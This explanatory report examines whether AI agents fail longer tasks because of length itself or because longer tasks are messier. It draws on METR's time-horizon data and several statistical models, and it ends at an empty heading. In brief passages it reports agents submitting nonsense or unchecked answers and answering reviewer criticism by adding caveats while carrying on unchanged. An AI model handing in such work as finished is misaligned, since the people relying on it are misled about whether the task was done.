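# Does AI agent success fall with task length itself, or with the messiness of longer tasks?

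## What task length and messiness mean, and why they rise together

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task without human intervention. Researchers usually measure agents with benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks on which they count successes. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added a second measurement by paying skilled people to do the tasks and timing them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared the success of 16 models with human time on 170 tasks. The average success rate fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling of human time, and a straight line against the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the agents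 of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, and less than one time in ten on tasks that take more than about four hours.

Agents have improved a great deal since. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 Anthropic model, solved 94% of METR's tasks of between 16 minutes and about an hour, according to a forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Success still falls as tasks get longer, but the fall now starts at greater lengths. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the same model fails half the time on tasks of around 12 hours.

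The dispute is about why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Tasks that take people longer also tend to be less clearly specified and harder to check, and they may be harder to do. So success could fall because of length itself, the messiness of long tasks, or their difficulty, which human completion time measures only roughly.

### The time horizon measure

Task length here means how long a skilled person takes to complete the task, not how long the AI takes. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR gave most tasks to several skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, and took the geometric mean of their successful times, so one very slow person does not dominate the figure. For example, times of one hour and four hours combine to two hours. Where METR had no usable attempt, it used an expert's estimate. Both kinds of figure have sizeable errors.

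A success curve gives an agent's predicted probability of success as a function of task length. Kwa and colleagues gave the curve this form:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The other two symbols, h and β, are properties of the agent, estimated from its record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the model predicts a 50% chance of success, called the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), is a straight line in log t. If the formula's logarithms are base 2, β is the drop in log-odds for each doubling of task length.

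Kwa and colleagues also found that the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. An agent with that slope and a time horizon of one hour would succeed on about 80% of 12-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Success declines gradually with task length, with no sudden drop at the horizon.

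These percentages describe a group of tasks and are a poor guide to any single one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, in the middle of that range. Something other than length separated the tasks it always completed from those it never did.

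*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the success curve as the average success rate over tasks of length t drawn from a particular pool of tasks. The curve therefore reflects everything that tasks of a given length in the pool have in common. If the two-hour tasks are vaguer than the ten-minute tasks, the curve already includes the effect of that vagueness.

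The tasks in METR's pool change in character as they get longer. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, with "run.sh" among the options. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular-dynamics simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to make a trading back-test up to thirty times faster with custom CUDA kernels (programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips) while preserving everything the original tool does.

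Poor planning doesn't cause failures on the shell-script question. The data conversion requires an agent to guess the rules and find a way to test the guess. On the CUDA job, an agent can reach the speed target but break something in the process. Eight hours of shell-script questions would not present the same difficulties as the CUDA job.

Tasks of different lengths also tend to come from different collections. Those under a minute are single-step exercises that METR wrote for the paper. Nearly all the others come from HCAST, a suite of software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, or RE-Bench, a suite of seven machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues noticed an abrupt drop in success between the tasks under a minute and the HCAST tasks just above them in length. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 100% on the short exercises, 58%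 on HCAST and 4% on RE-Bench. The collection changes along with the length, so length may not explain all of the drop.

METR also requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. METR treats a search for a few details in ten million words of text the same way, since many people or many copies of an AI could divide the text between them. Its example of a proper multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

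The rule is sensible, because an agent that can do one of the maths problems can do all thousand by starting afresh each time. But repetition is also the simplest way to lengthen a task without changing its kind. With repetition excluded, a task counts as long only if its later steps depend on its earlier ones, so lengthening a task also changes its structure somewhat, by definition.

### What makes a task messy

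Messiness means the features that make a task less structured than an exam question. The most familiar is poor specification, where the instructions leave open what a good result would be. For example, instructions to train a good small language model might set a target for accuracy but not for speed, and a model that takes a minute to produce each fragment of a word would then meet the target and be useless. Another feature is missing feedback. The person or agent may be unable to test an answer before handing it in, or to tell whether they caused a change in the system. Kwa and colleagues give the example of tuning a network of computers that also sometimes slows down and fails for unrelated reasons.

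Checking concerns whether a program can decide if the finished work succeeded or a person has to judge it. In a dynamic environment, conditions that affect the result change even when the agent does nothing. Kwa and colleagues classed a task as having irreversible errors if a practitioner at the 20th percentile of skill, among people with the right background, would have more than a one-in-five chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work. They rated HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on sixteen such factors and counted how many each task had.

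The messiness ratings depend on the rater. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, told Filan (2026), in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that a colleague would call none of METR's tasks messy, since each has a scoring program and instructions that set out what to do. Rein added that in ordinary work, much of the challenge is finding out what to do. "Messy" in METR's data therefore means messy for a benchmark task.

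Even on that restricted scale, Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks tend to be longer, with very few tasks that were both short and very messy. Part of the reason is that longer tasks leave more room for messiness. A three-second question can contain one small ambiguity at most, whereas a day's work involves dozens of decisions that the instructions don't cover, more chances to do something that can't be undone, and more time for the surroundings to change. Messiness also makes tasks longer, because someone who has vague instructions must spend time finding out what the client wants. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) added that most tasks that take months require collaboration, and that every task in its suite is self-contained.

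Benchmark builders push the other way, because they need long tasks that a program can score. Much of the reason is the time that human grading takes. METR makes about a thousand runs to evaluate one model. In a side experiment, Kwa and colleagues had people grade solutions to real software issues, most of them small, and staff who maintained the code took 3.5 minutes per solution on average. At that rate, a thousand runs would take nearly 60 hours of expert review per model, and an eight-hour project takes longer to review than a small fix. Human grading can also be inconsistent, and grading errors would blur the success curve. The maintainers' scores correlated at between 88 and 91%, but those of outside contractors at only 50 to 60%.

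So the long tasks in a benchmark are the tidier examples of long work. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour. It has also noted that any task a program can grade can be used to train AI models, and that developers train on such tasks extensively, so models may do better on them than on equally long work of other kinds. The suite also keeps changing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements, published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the added tasks include some that should take people far longer than those in the original suite and some that are more open-ended.

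### How length can look guilty when it is not

When task length and messiness rise together, the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. Statisticians call the overlooked variable a confounder. The invented figures below show one agent's results on 200 tasks, 100 short and 100 long.

| | Clean tasks | Messy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (about 30 minutes) | 72 of 90 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
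| Long (about 4 hours) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Task length has no effect on this agent, which solves 80% of clean tasks and 30% of messy ones whether they take half an hour or four hours. But the long tasks are mostly messy and the short ones mostly clean, so its overall success rate drops from 75% to 40% as tasks get longer. Anyone who fitted a success curve to the right-hand column alone would get a normal-looking curve with a slope of 0.5 per doubling of task length, not far from the slope of about 0.6 for METR's real agents.

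Conversely, if only length lowered success, messy tasks would still fail more often because most of them are long. Difficulty can also be a confounder. Short messy tasks and long clean ones make it possible to tell these cases apart, but there are few of each. If a benchmark had neither, no statistical method could separate the two explanations.

If half of the invented agent's long tasks were clean, instead of a fifth, its success on long tasks would rise from 40% to 55% and its fitted time horizon would lengthen, although the agent itself would be the same. METR's March note lists this sensitivity to the mix of tasks as its main source of uncertainty. METR's suite has about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the types of task common at a given length have a lot of influence on the estimate. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, the horizon's doubling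 time, measured over models released since 2024, fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributed this to the new tasks, which had a slightly different spread of difficulty and were chosen without a rigid selection rule.

### Prediction and causation

Length can predict whether an agent succeeds without causing it to fail. It predicts success to the extent that we can forecast whether an agent will complete a task from the time the task takes a human, and nothing else. To cause failure, length would have to make the agent fail more often when a task is lengthened and everything else about it is held fixed. For the invented agent in the table, length predicts success well but causes no failures.

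There is fairly good evidence that task length predicts AI success, at least on METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 of them with results from 26 AI systems and found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts its difficulty for AI across the whole range. The relationship was weak between two and 30 minutes, where tasks of quite different lengths were about equally hard for AI. A forecaster can use human time alone to predict how an agent will do on more tasks from the same pool, without knowing why longer tasks are harder, so long as the mix of tasks stays the same.

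The cause of failures matters for deciding how to fix them. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two readings of METR's curve. In the first, long tasks are long because they are hard, and agents fail because they aren't clever enough to solve them. In the second, long tasks have many steps, and an agent whose behaviour is somewhat random will eventually make a critical error at one of them. If the number of steps is to blame, cutting a project into short pieces and checking each one should help. If the instructions are vague, the remedy is to write better ones, because cutting up the project would only produce several vague short tasks. If the work is too hard, neither remedy helps much.

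One small experiment separates the two questions. Kwa and colleagues took an HCAST task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. Baseliners then needed 53 minutes instead of 24. With a slope of 0.6, the extra time should have cut the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, from 34% to about 21%, but it rose to 50%. The original question had referred to the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file was named "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely and found the document more often. A change that more than doubled the human time therefore made this task easier for the AI. This is weak evidence about length or messiness in general, because it comes from a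 single task and the new wording removed a misleading search phrase as well as a clue.

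## The view that length itself lowers success

The simplest argument that length itself lowers success is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake it can't undo. METR made a version of this argument when it introduced its measure, noting that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step.

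### Why METR chose length

In his interview with Filan, David Rein explained why METR measures tasks by how long they take people. Most benchmarks rank questions by how few people can answer them. By that standard AI systems had become very strong, since they could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems, yet they still failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wanted a scale that left expertise out, so it times people who already have the relevant skills. Rein's intuition was that their time reflects something like the number of actions a task requires. He admitted that this number is hard to define, and that METR's attempts to analyse it directly had produced few insights.

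Rein thought the obvious alternatives were worse. Asking people to rate each task's difficulty, or counting how many of them failed, would mostly have METR measuring expertise again. Failed attempts are also hard to interpret, because the person may never have used a crucial tool, got bored, or given up early to move on to another paid task.

Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January note, described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. He thinks it is useful mainly because it puts tasks that take from a second to many hours on one scale, so METR can estimate how fast agents improve even when the figure for any one agent is imprecise. He and Rein gave reasons to measure tasks by length, but the claim that length causes failures needs a separate argument.

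### A constant failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, asked why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour task, which looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. He answered with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail.

Suppose an agent has the same small chance, r, of a fatal error in every minute of human work that a task contains. To complete a task of t minutes, the agent has to get through all of them without a fatal error. If we cut the task into n equal slices, the agent survives each slice with probability 1 − rt/n and the whole task with probability (1 − rt/n)^n. As the slices get thinner, this approaches e^(−rt). The agent's half-life, h, is the task length at which that probability equals one half, so h = ln 2 / r. Substituting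 for r gives

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

On this view, an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, just as the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample falls with time. The agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is METR's 50% time horizon. That one number is enough to calculate its success rate at any other task length.

For example, an agent with a half-life of 60 minutes has about a 1.2% chance of failing in each minute of human work. It succeeds on about 84% of 15-minute tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Each doubling of length squares the probability of success. In Ord's illustration, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is his answer to the puzzle about the 16-hour task. High reliability requires much shorter tasks in this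 model. The agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to nine minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute.

Ord proposed that success falls with length because a longer task is a longer chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must complete. If the subtasks are equally long, and the agent has the same independent chance of failing each one, success falls exponentially with the length of the chain. The subtasks can also differ in length, because the model requires only that an agent's chance of completing a stretch of work depends on the total human time in it. Under this model, one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, and a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks are equally difficult to complete from start to finish. This is the purest form of the length view, because only the amount of work in a task matters.

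Ord tested the formula on the data in METR's March 2025 paper. He drew exponential curves over the success rates of six agents, next to METR's logistic curves. His curves matched the data better for some agents and worse for others, and he judged the two kinds about equally good overall. He preferred the exponential because it needs one number per agent, while the logistic needs two. Rein told Filan that METR had tried several curves and that the logistic fitted better, though he wasn't sure how much weight to give a better fit over a simpler model.

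The model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's results grew at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. Under the model, if progress halves an agent's failure rate, every horizon doubles. This is only weak support, because any success curve that shifts to longer tasks without changing shape gives the same result.

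Ord claimed only that something like a constant failure rate seemed roughly true and that the data didn't justify a more complicated assumption. He had done no formal test of fit, and he left open whether the pattern would hold on other sets of tasks. He also pointed out that people didn't follow it. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so a constant failure rate would have given them about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the average may combine strong and weak baseliners. The comparison is also imperfect because METR's payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up.

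### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

In Ord's model, an agent with half-life h succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322h, so its 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio of four to six. Ord compared his prediction with only one agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, and considered the difference from his prediction to be within the margin of error.

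A wider gap means success falls more gradually than a constant rate implies. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the table compares Ord's formula with a METR curve that has a typical slope of 0.6 per doubling.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

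Ord's and METR's models give similar success rates for short tasks but very different ones for long tasks. On eight-hour tasks, an agent would succeed about once in 256 attempts under Ord's model and about once in seven under METR's.

The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons isn't very reliable, though. METR reads both horizons off one curve with two adjustable numbers. Kwa explained in METR's January note that an agent that gets better at long tasks can therefore appear to get worse at the 80% level. Occasional failures on trivial tasks also distort the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests this on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons were about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, a gap of about ten times. When METR replaced the agent's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the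 80% horizon rose to over two. The gap shrank to roughly four times, although the agent's results on long tasks had not changed.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimated that 80% of single baseliner times are within a factor of about three of the true task length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. An approximate correction for these errors put Opus 4.6's time horizons at about 7 hours 40 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 15 minutes for 80% success. That sixfold gap is still about twice what Ord's formula predicts, but METR warned that the correction is very uncertain.

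A mix of tasks can also widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, as Ord noted in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of its tasks and four hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each kind. Averaged over both, its 80% horizon is about 10 minutes and its 50% horizon about 45 minutes. The gap is 4.5 times, within METR's range. At two hours, the agent succeeds on 71% of the second kind of task and almost none of the first. Success falls slowly after that because nearly all the remaining successes are on the second kind.

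The size of the gap also depends on how the analysis handles tasks that are unusually easy or hard for their length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) presents a model that allows for such tasks, and in it the 80% horizon moves by about a factor of ten. So METR's figures count against a single failure rate for each agent across all tasks, but they are compatible with a rate that is constant within each task and differs between tasks.

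### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) thought a constant failure rate implausible, because risks in other fields change over time. People's risk of dying, for example, is high in infancy, then low until old age. He refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use for failure rates that rise or fall over time. In this report's notation, the curve is p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ). When κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls during the task, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model he tested, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. He concluded that agents do better as they go on because they overcome problems along the way, and that people do this more.

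In February 2026, Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writing that agents probably don't have a constant half-life. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A more flexible curve always fits somewhat better, but that alone wouldn't put κ on the same side of 1 every time.

Hamilton's result isn't fully independent of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. In his formula, a gap of four to six times corresponds to κ between about 0.82 and 0.63, so he and METR were largely describing the same gradual curve. The data don't favour his Weibull curve over METR's logistic curve, as each fitted seven of the 14 AI models better. Hamilton also acknowledged that length and difficulty are so closely tied in this data that he couldn't say which of them his curves describe.

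Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that METR's logistic curve doesn't imply that the failure rate falls during a task. If an agent's success follows the curve and its 50% horizon is at least four times its 80% horizon, a mix of tasks with different constant failure rates can reproduce the curve exactly. So can a mix in which the rate rises during every task. Measuring the curve more precisely can't rule out these possibilities. For o3 and GPT-5, the estimated curves were slightly too steep for a mix of constant rates, which would suggest a rising rate, but Zhao gave no error ranges for the slopes.

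A separate analysis of repeated runs, also by Zhao, found no sign that failure rates fall within a task. Ord may therefore have given up the constant failure rate too readily. METR's data contains each task at only one length, so to find out how the rate changes, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping it at successive points.

### Agents that recover from mistakes

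In most software work, one mistake doesn't ruin the whole task, because an agent that writes a faulty function can run it, see the error and fix it. Kwa and colleagues noted that very few of their tasks become impossible after a single mistake, partly because such tasks would have made it more expensive to time people. The main exception is submitting an answer too early. They also read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and found that 12 of GPT-4's failures and 2 of o1's came from repeating an action that hadn't worked.

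Ord's formula can allow for recovery if a fatal error means a mistake that the agent doesn't repair. Suppose an agent makes a mistake every 20 minutes of human work on average and repairs three in four. It then makes an unrepaired mistake every 80 minutes, which gives it a half-life of about 55 minutes. An agent that makes just as many mistakes but repairs seven in eight has a half-life of about 111 minutes. Better recovery lengthens the half-life without changing the shape of the curve.

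That works only if the chance of repair stays the same throughout the task. An agent that has learned its way around a codebase may catch more of its later mistakes, which lowers the failure rate. But an early mistake may become harder to repair as later work comes to depend on it, which raises the rate. An agent that stops working also can't fix its mistakes, however good it is at noticing them. Half of o1's failures in the sample, 16 of 32, came from abandoning the task too soon, compared with eight of GPT-4's 31. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because o1 completed more tasks and its failures were therefore on harder ones.

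### The hardest step

Agents could also fail more often on longer tasks even if mistakes don't accumulate. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a LessWrong post, Jacob Hilton suggested that a task is about as hard as its hardest subtask, and that longer tasks are more likely to contain a very hard one. In his model, each subtask is assigned a random number, and the agent is also assigned random numbers, with more for a more capable agent. The agent succeeds if the highest number overall is one of its own. An agent with 40 numbers has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task with 10 subtasks, a 50% chance with 40 subtasks, and a 20% chance with 160.

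If the number of subtasks is proportional to task length, the probability of success is h/(h + t), where t is the task length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. This is exactly METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.69 per doubling of task length, which makes the 50% horizon four times the 80% horizon. METR's fitted slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.49 to 0.78, with 12 below 0.69. Hilton expected the fitted slopes to be a little low, because errors in the human times flatten the curve. His model therefore matches METR's gap between the two horizons better than Ord's does, and it has only one adjustable number per agent.

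Hilton saw faults in both models. Ord's doesn't account for agents recovering from small errors, and Hilton's doesn't account for agents failing on steps easier than the hardest one. He thought a combined model would be best but that the data was too noisy to fit one. Ord replied beneath the post that he regarded the constant rate as a null hypothesis, which he expected another model to beat eventually.

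The two models produce similar curves but make different predictions about long, easy tasks. If mistakes accumulate, adding easy steps should lower an agent's success, even if it can do each one almost every time. The extra steps should make little difference if the hardest step decides the outcome.

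## The view that messiness does the damage

People who blame messiness think agents fail on long tasks mostly because long tasks tend to have vague goals and poor feedback. They expect agents to have far less trouble with a long task that has a clear goal and a reliable test. In their view, whether an agent can tell that its work has gone wrong matters more than the number of hours in a task, but neither Ord's formula nor Hilton's has a term for whether the agent can tell.

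### What METR found in failed runs

Kwa and colleagues came to a cautious version of this view while reading the 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1 and assigning each run a single cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan or unsuitable tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
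| Other | 1 | 1 |

None of these categories is "unclear instructions" or "no feedback", so the counts don't show that messiness caused the failures. The closest category is abandoning the task too early, which includes both submitting a solution without checking it and submitting nonsense. Kwa and colleagues didn't count the two separately. The sample also contains only failures, and agents may have skipped checks just as often in successful runs.

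The evidence for messiness comes from the readers' observations. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback and when they had to look for information. Two of the hardest tasks for their length, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", both require the agent to work out a hidden function when every probe uses substantial resources. These two tasks are better evidence than the counts because they are compared with tasks of similar length. But there are only two of them, and working out a hidden function may be hard for reasons other than messiness.

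In another task, the agent had to experiment with an API, an interface that programs use to send each other requests. The instructions mentioned a file that explained the API. Agents typically guessed at the requests and opened the file only after getting an error. Without the error, they would have had no reason to doubt their guesses.

### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

Kwa and colleagues also listed five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which limits the form an answer can take and leaves little need for value judgements. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few tasks require an agent to economise on a limited resource, and few penalise a single mistake as heavily as chess does. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

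METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) applies the point about scoring to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. In that benchmark, a program judges each pull request, or proposed code change, in place of the project's maintainers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses the five differences to argue that METR's headline curve describes contrived work. He prefers the results on the messiest half of the tasks, where no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so that figure can't separate the two explanations.

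The five differences give good reason to expect agents to do worse on real work than on METR tasks of the same length. They don't explain why success falls with length inside the benchmark, where a program scores both short and long tasks. Messiness can explain that decline only through a feature that varies among METR's own tasks. The best candidate is whether an agent can check its work before submitting it. A program scores the "blackbox" task at the end, for example, but the agent has no easy way to find out beforehand whether its answer is right.

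### Checking and the cost of length

Suppose a task consists of equal steps, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If it can't check its work, it completes ten steps without a mistake 35% of the time, and a hundred steps about once in 38,000 attempts. Now suppose it can run a test after every step and redoes the step until the test passes. Correct work always passes, but some faulty work does too. The table gives the chance of finishing with no faulty step.

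| Share of faulty work the test catches | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no test) | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

To do this, the agent needs about 11 attempts for every ten steps. With the better test, going from ten steps to a hundred lowers its success rate by ten percentage points. With no test, the longer task becomes practically impossible. Length still lowers success, but the size of the drop depends on how good the checks are. Ord's model is consistent with this if the failure rate differs between tasks that an agent can check and tasks that it can't.

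The invented agent has a 90% chance of success on every retry. A real agent that misunderstands a step may fail it every time, and then a test only shows that it is stuck. Checking therefore protects against slips that accumulate, but it doesn't help much if, as in Hilton's model, the hardest step decides the outcome.

### Practice on tasks that a program can score

Agents may also be better at checkable work because developers can train them on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can score far more attempts than people can. Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Willison (2025) quotes a similar argument from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said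 that to practise a task, a model must be able to start again from the beginning, make many attempts efficiently, and receive a score for each.

These conditions favour clean tasks, because it's harder to start again after an irreversible mistake or when the surroundings keep changing, and harder to score work with a vague goal. But the conditions also favour short tasks, because a model can practise a ten-minute task many more times than a two-day one for the same money. Training would therefore leave agents weaker on long tasks even if every task were clean.

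### Greenblatt's easy-to-verify tasks

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, combined the checking and training arguments in a 2026 post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering). He claims that agents do best on software tasks that they can check easily and cheaply, and that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. He estimated that in March 2026 the 50% time horizon on such tasks was somewhere between a month and several years, about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. He had expected it to be about four times longer.

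His explanation is that an agent can write a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving its work against them. Bad decisions along the way usually aren't fatal, because a later test exposes them. Several agents can write separate tests, so one faulty test doesn't spoil the result. Agents seem especially good at replicating existing software, the kind of task in the MirrorCode benchmark.

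Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. He judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of that work, though the code was poor and he had to nudge them to keep going. On a hard but easily checked AI research task, they made only as much progress as a person would in a few days to a little over a week, mostly because they weren't good at finding ideas or choosing between them. These are his own estimates of human time, and nobody timed a person on the same work.

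He thinks agents' success falls a lot when they can't check the work themselves, even if developers can score it for training, and that the further drop is much smaller when developers can't readily score it either. If he is right, checking during the task explains more of the gap than training does.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested a different reason for the long horizons, which is that these tasks are also easy to divide. A large team of people who knew little about the project could each pick a failing test, fix it and move on, so the real horizon might be a few days or a week. Greenblatt broadly agreed, and said that his own software mostly worked by splitting tasks up. A good set of tests may therefore help partly by turning a long task into many short ones. If so, his results are weaker evidence of how agents cope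 with long work that can't be divided.

### Agents on open-ended research

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Its main evidence is an experiment that all three worked on, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing power for experiments, and its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

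The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses and then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they found nearly all the same failings.

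This partly supports the messiness view, because within a single project the agents completed the engineering and failed at the parts that needed judgement. But a lack of feedback can't fully explain the failures, because the agents put their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review. The reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on in the same direction. They also stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, so they could have tried something else.

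According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team disagreed about the cause. Some members blamed a lack of creativity, and others thought the agents had locked themselves into early conclusions and couldn't make use of criticism. The evidence is also thin, since there were only two papers and the reviewers knew AI had written them.

One experiment can't show that the gap is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with newer models. Greenblatt has the impression that agents' judgement is improving much more slowly than their general skill, which would widen the gap. But he also estimates that the time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and he doesn't think that difference is growing quickly. Those tasks are presumably messier than METR's, so his estimate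 is some evidence against a widening gap in everyday software work.

### What the messiness view predicts

A small extension of METR's success curve makes the disagreement exact:

log-odds of success = a − b·log₂(t) − c·m

Here t is the task length, m is the messiness score, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from an agent's results. If only length lowers success, b should stay near its usual 0.6 after m enters the formula, and c should be about zero. If only messiness lowers success, b should shrink to about zero and c should be positive. Success on clean tasks would then barely change with length, and agents would fail on short messy tasks about as often as on equally messy long ones, like the invented agent with 100 short and 100 long tasks.

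The checking argument makes a slightly different prediction, that missing feedback should make the curve steeper but have only a modest effect on short tasks. In the table of steps, the agent without a test still completes a one-step task 90% of the time and falls far behind only as the steps add up. Vague goals should lower success even on short tasks, because an agent that has misread a request will produce the wrong thing however little work is involved. A single messiness score that counts both features could obscure this difference.

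Even Greenblatt doesn't expect a completely flat curve for clean tasks. He predicted that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on his easy-to-verify tasks would be years to decades and the 90% horizon more like hours or days. Taking those as one working year (2,000 hours) and one eight-hour day gives a slope of about 0.28 per doubling of task length, a little under half of METR's typical figure.

Short messy tasks are easy to find in ordinary work. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave the example of email. Most emails take people less than an hour to write, but a model asked to answer a job offer lacks information about the recipient's schedule and whether they want the job.

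METR found what looks like another example in its own code. One of its issues required adding simple comments to ten Python files. The maintainers needed less than five minutes, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 didn't complete it once in 30 runs. The task is short by the maintainers' time, but an outside contractor took 93 minutes, and nobody would have expected those models to succeed reliably on a task of that length.

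### Whether "messy" is a label for failure

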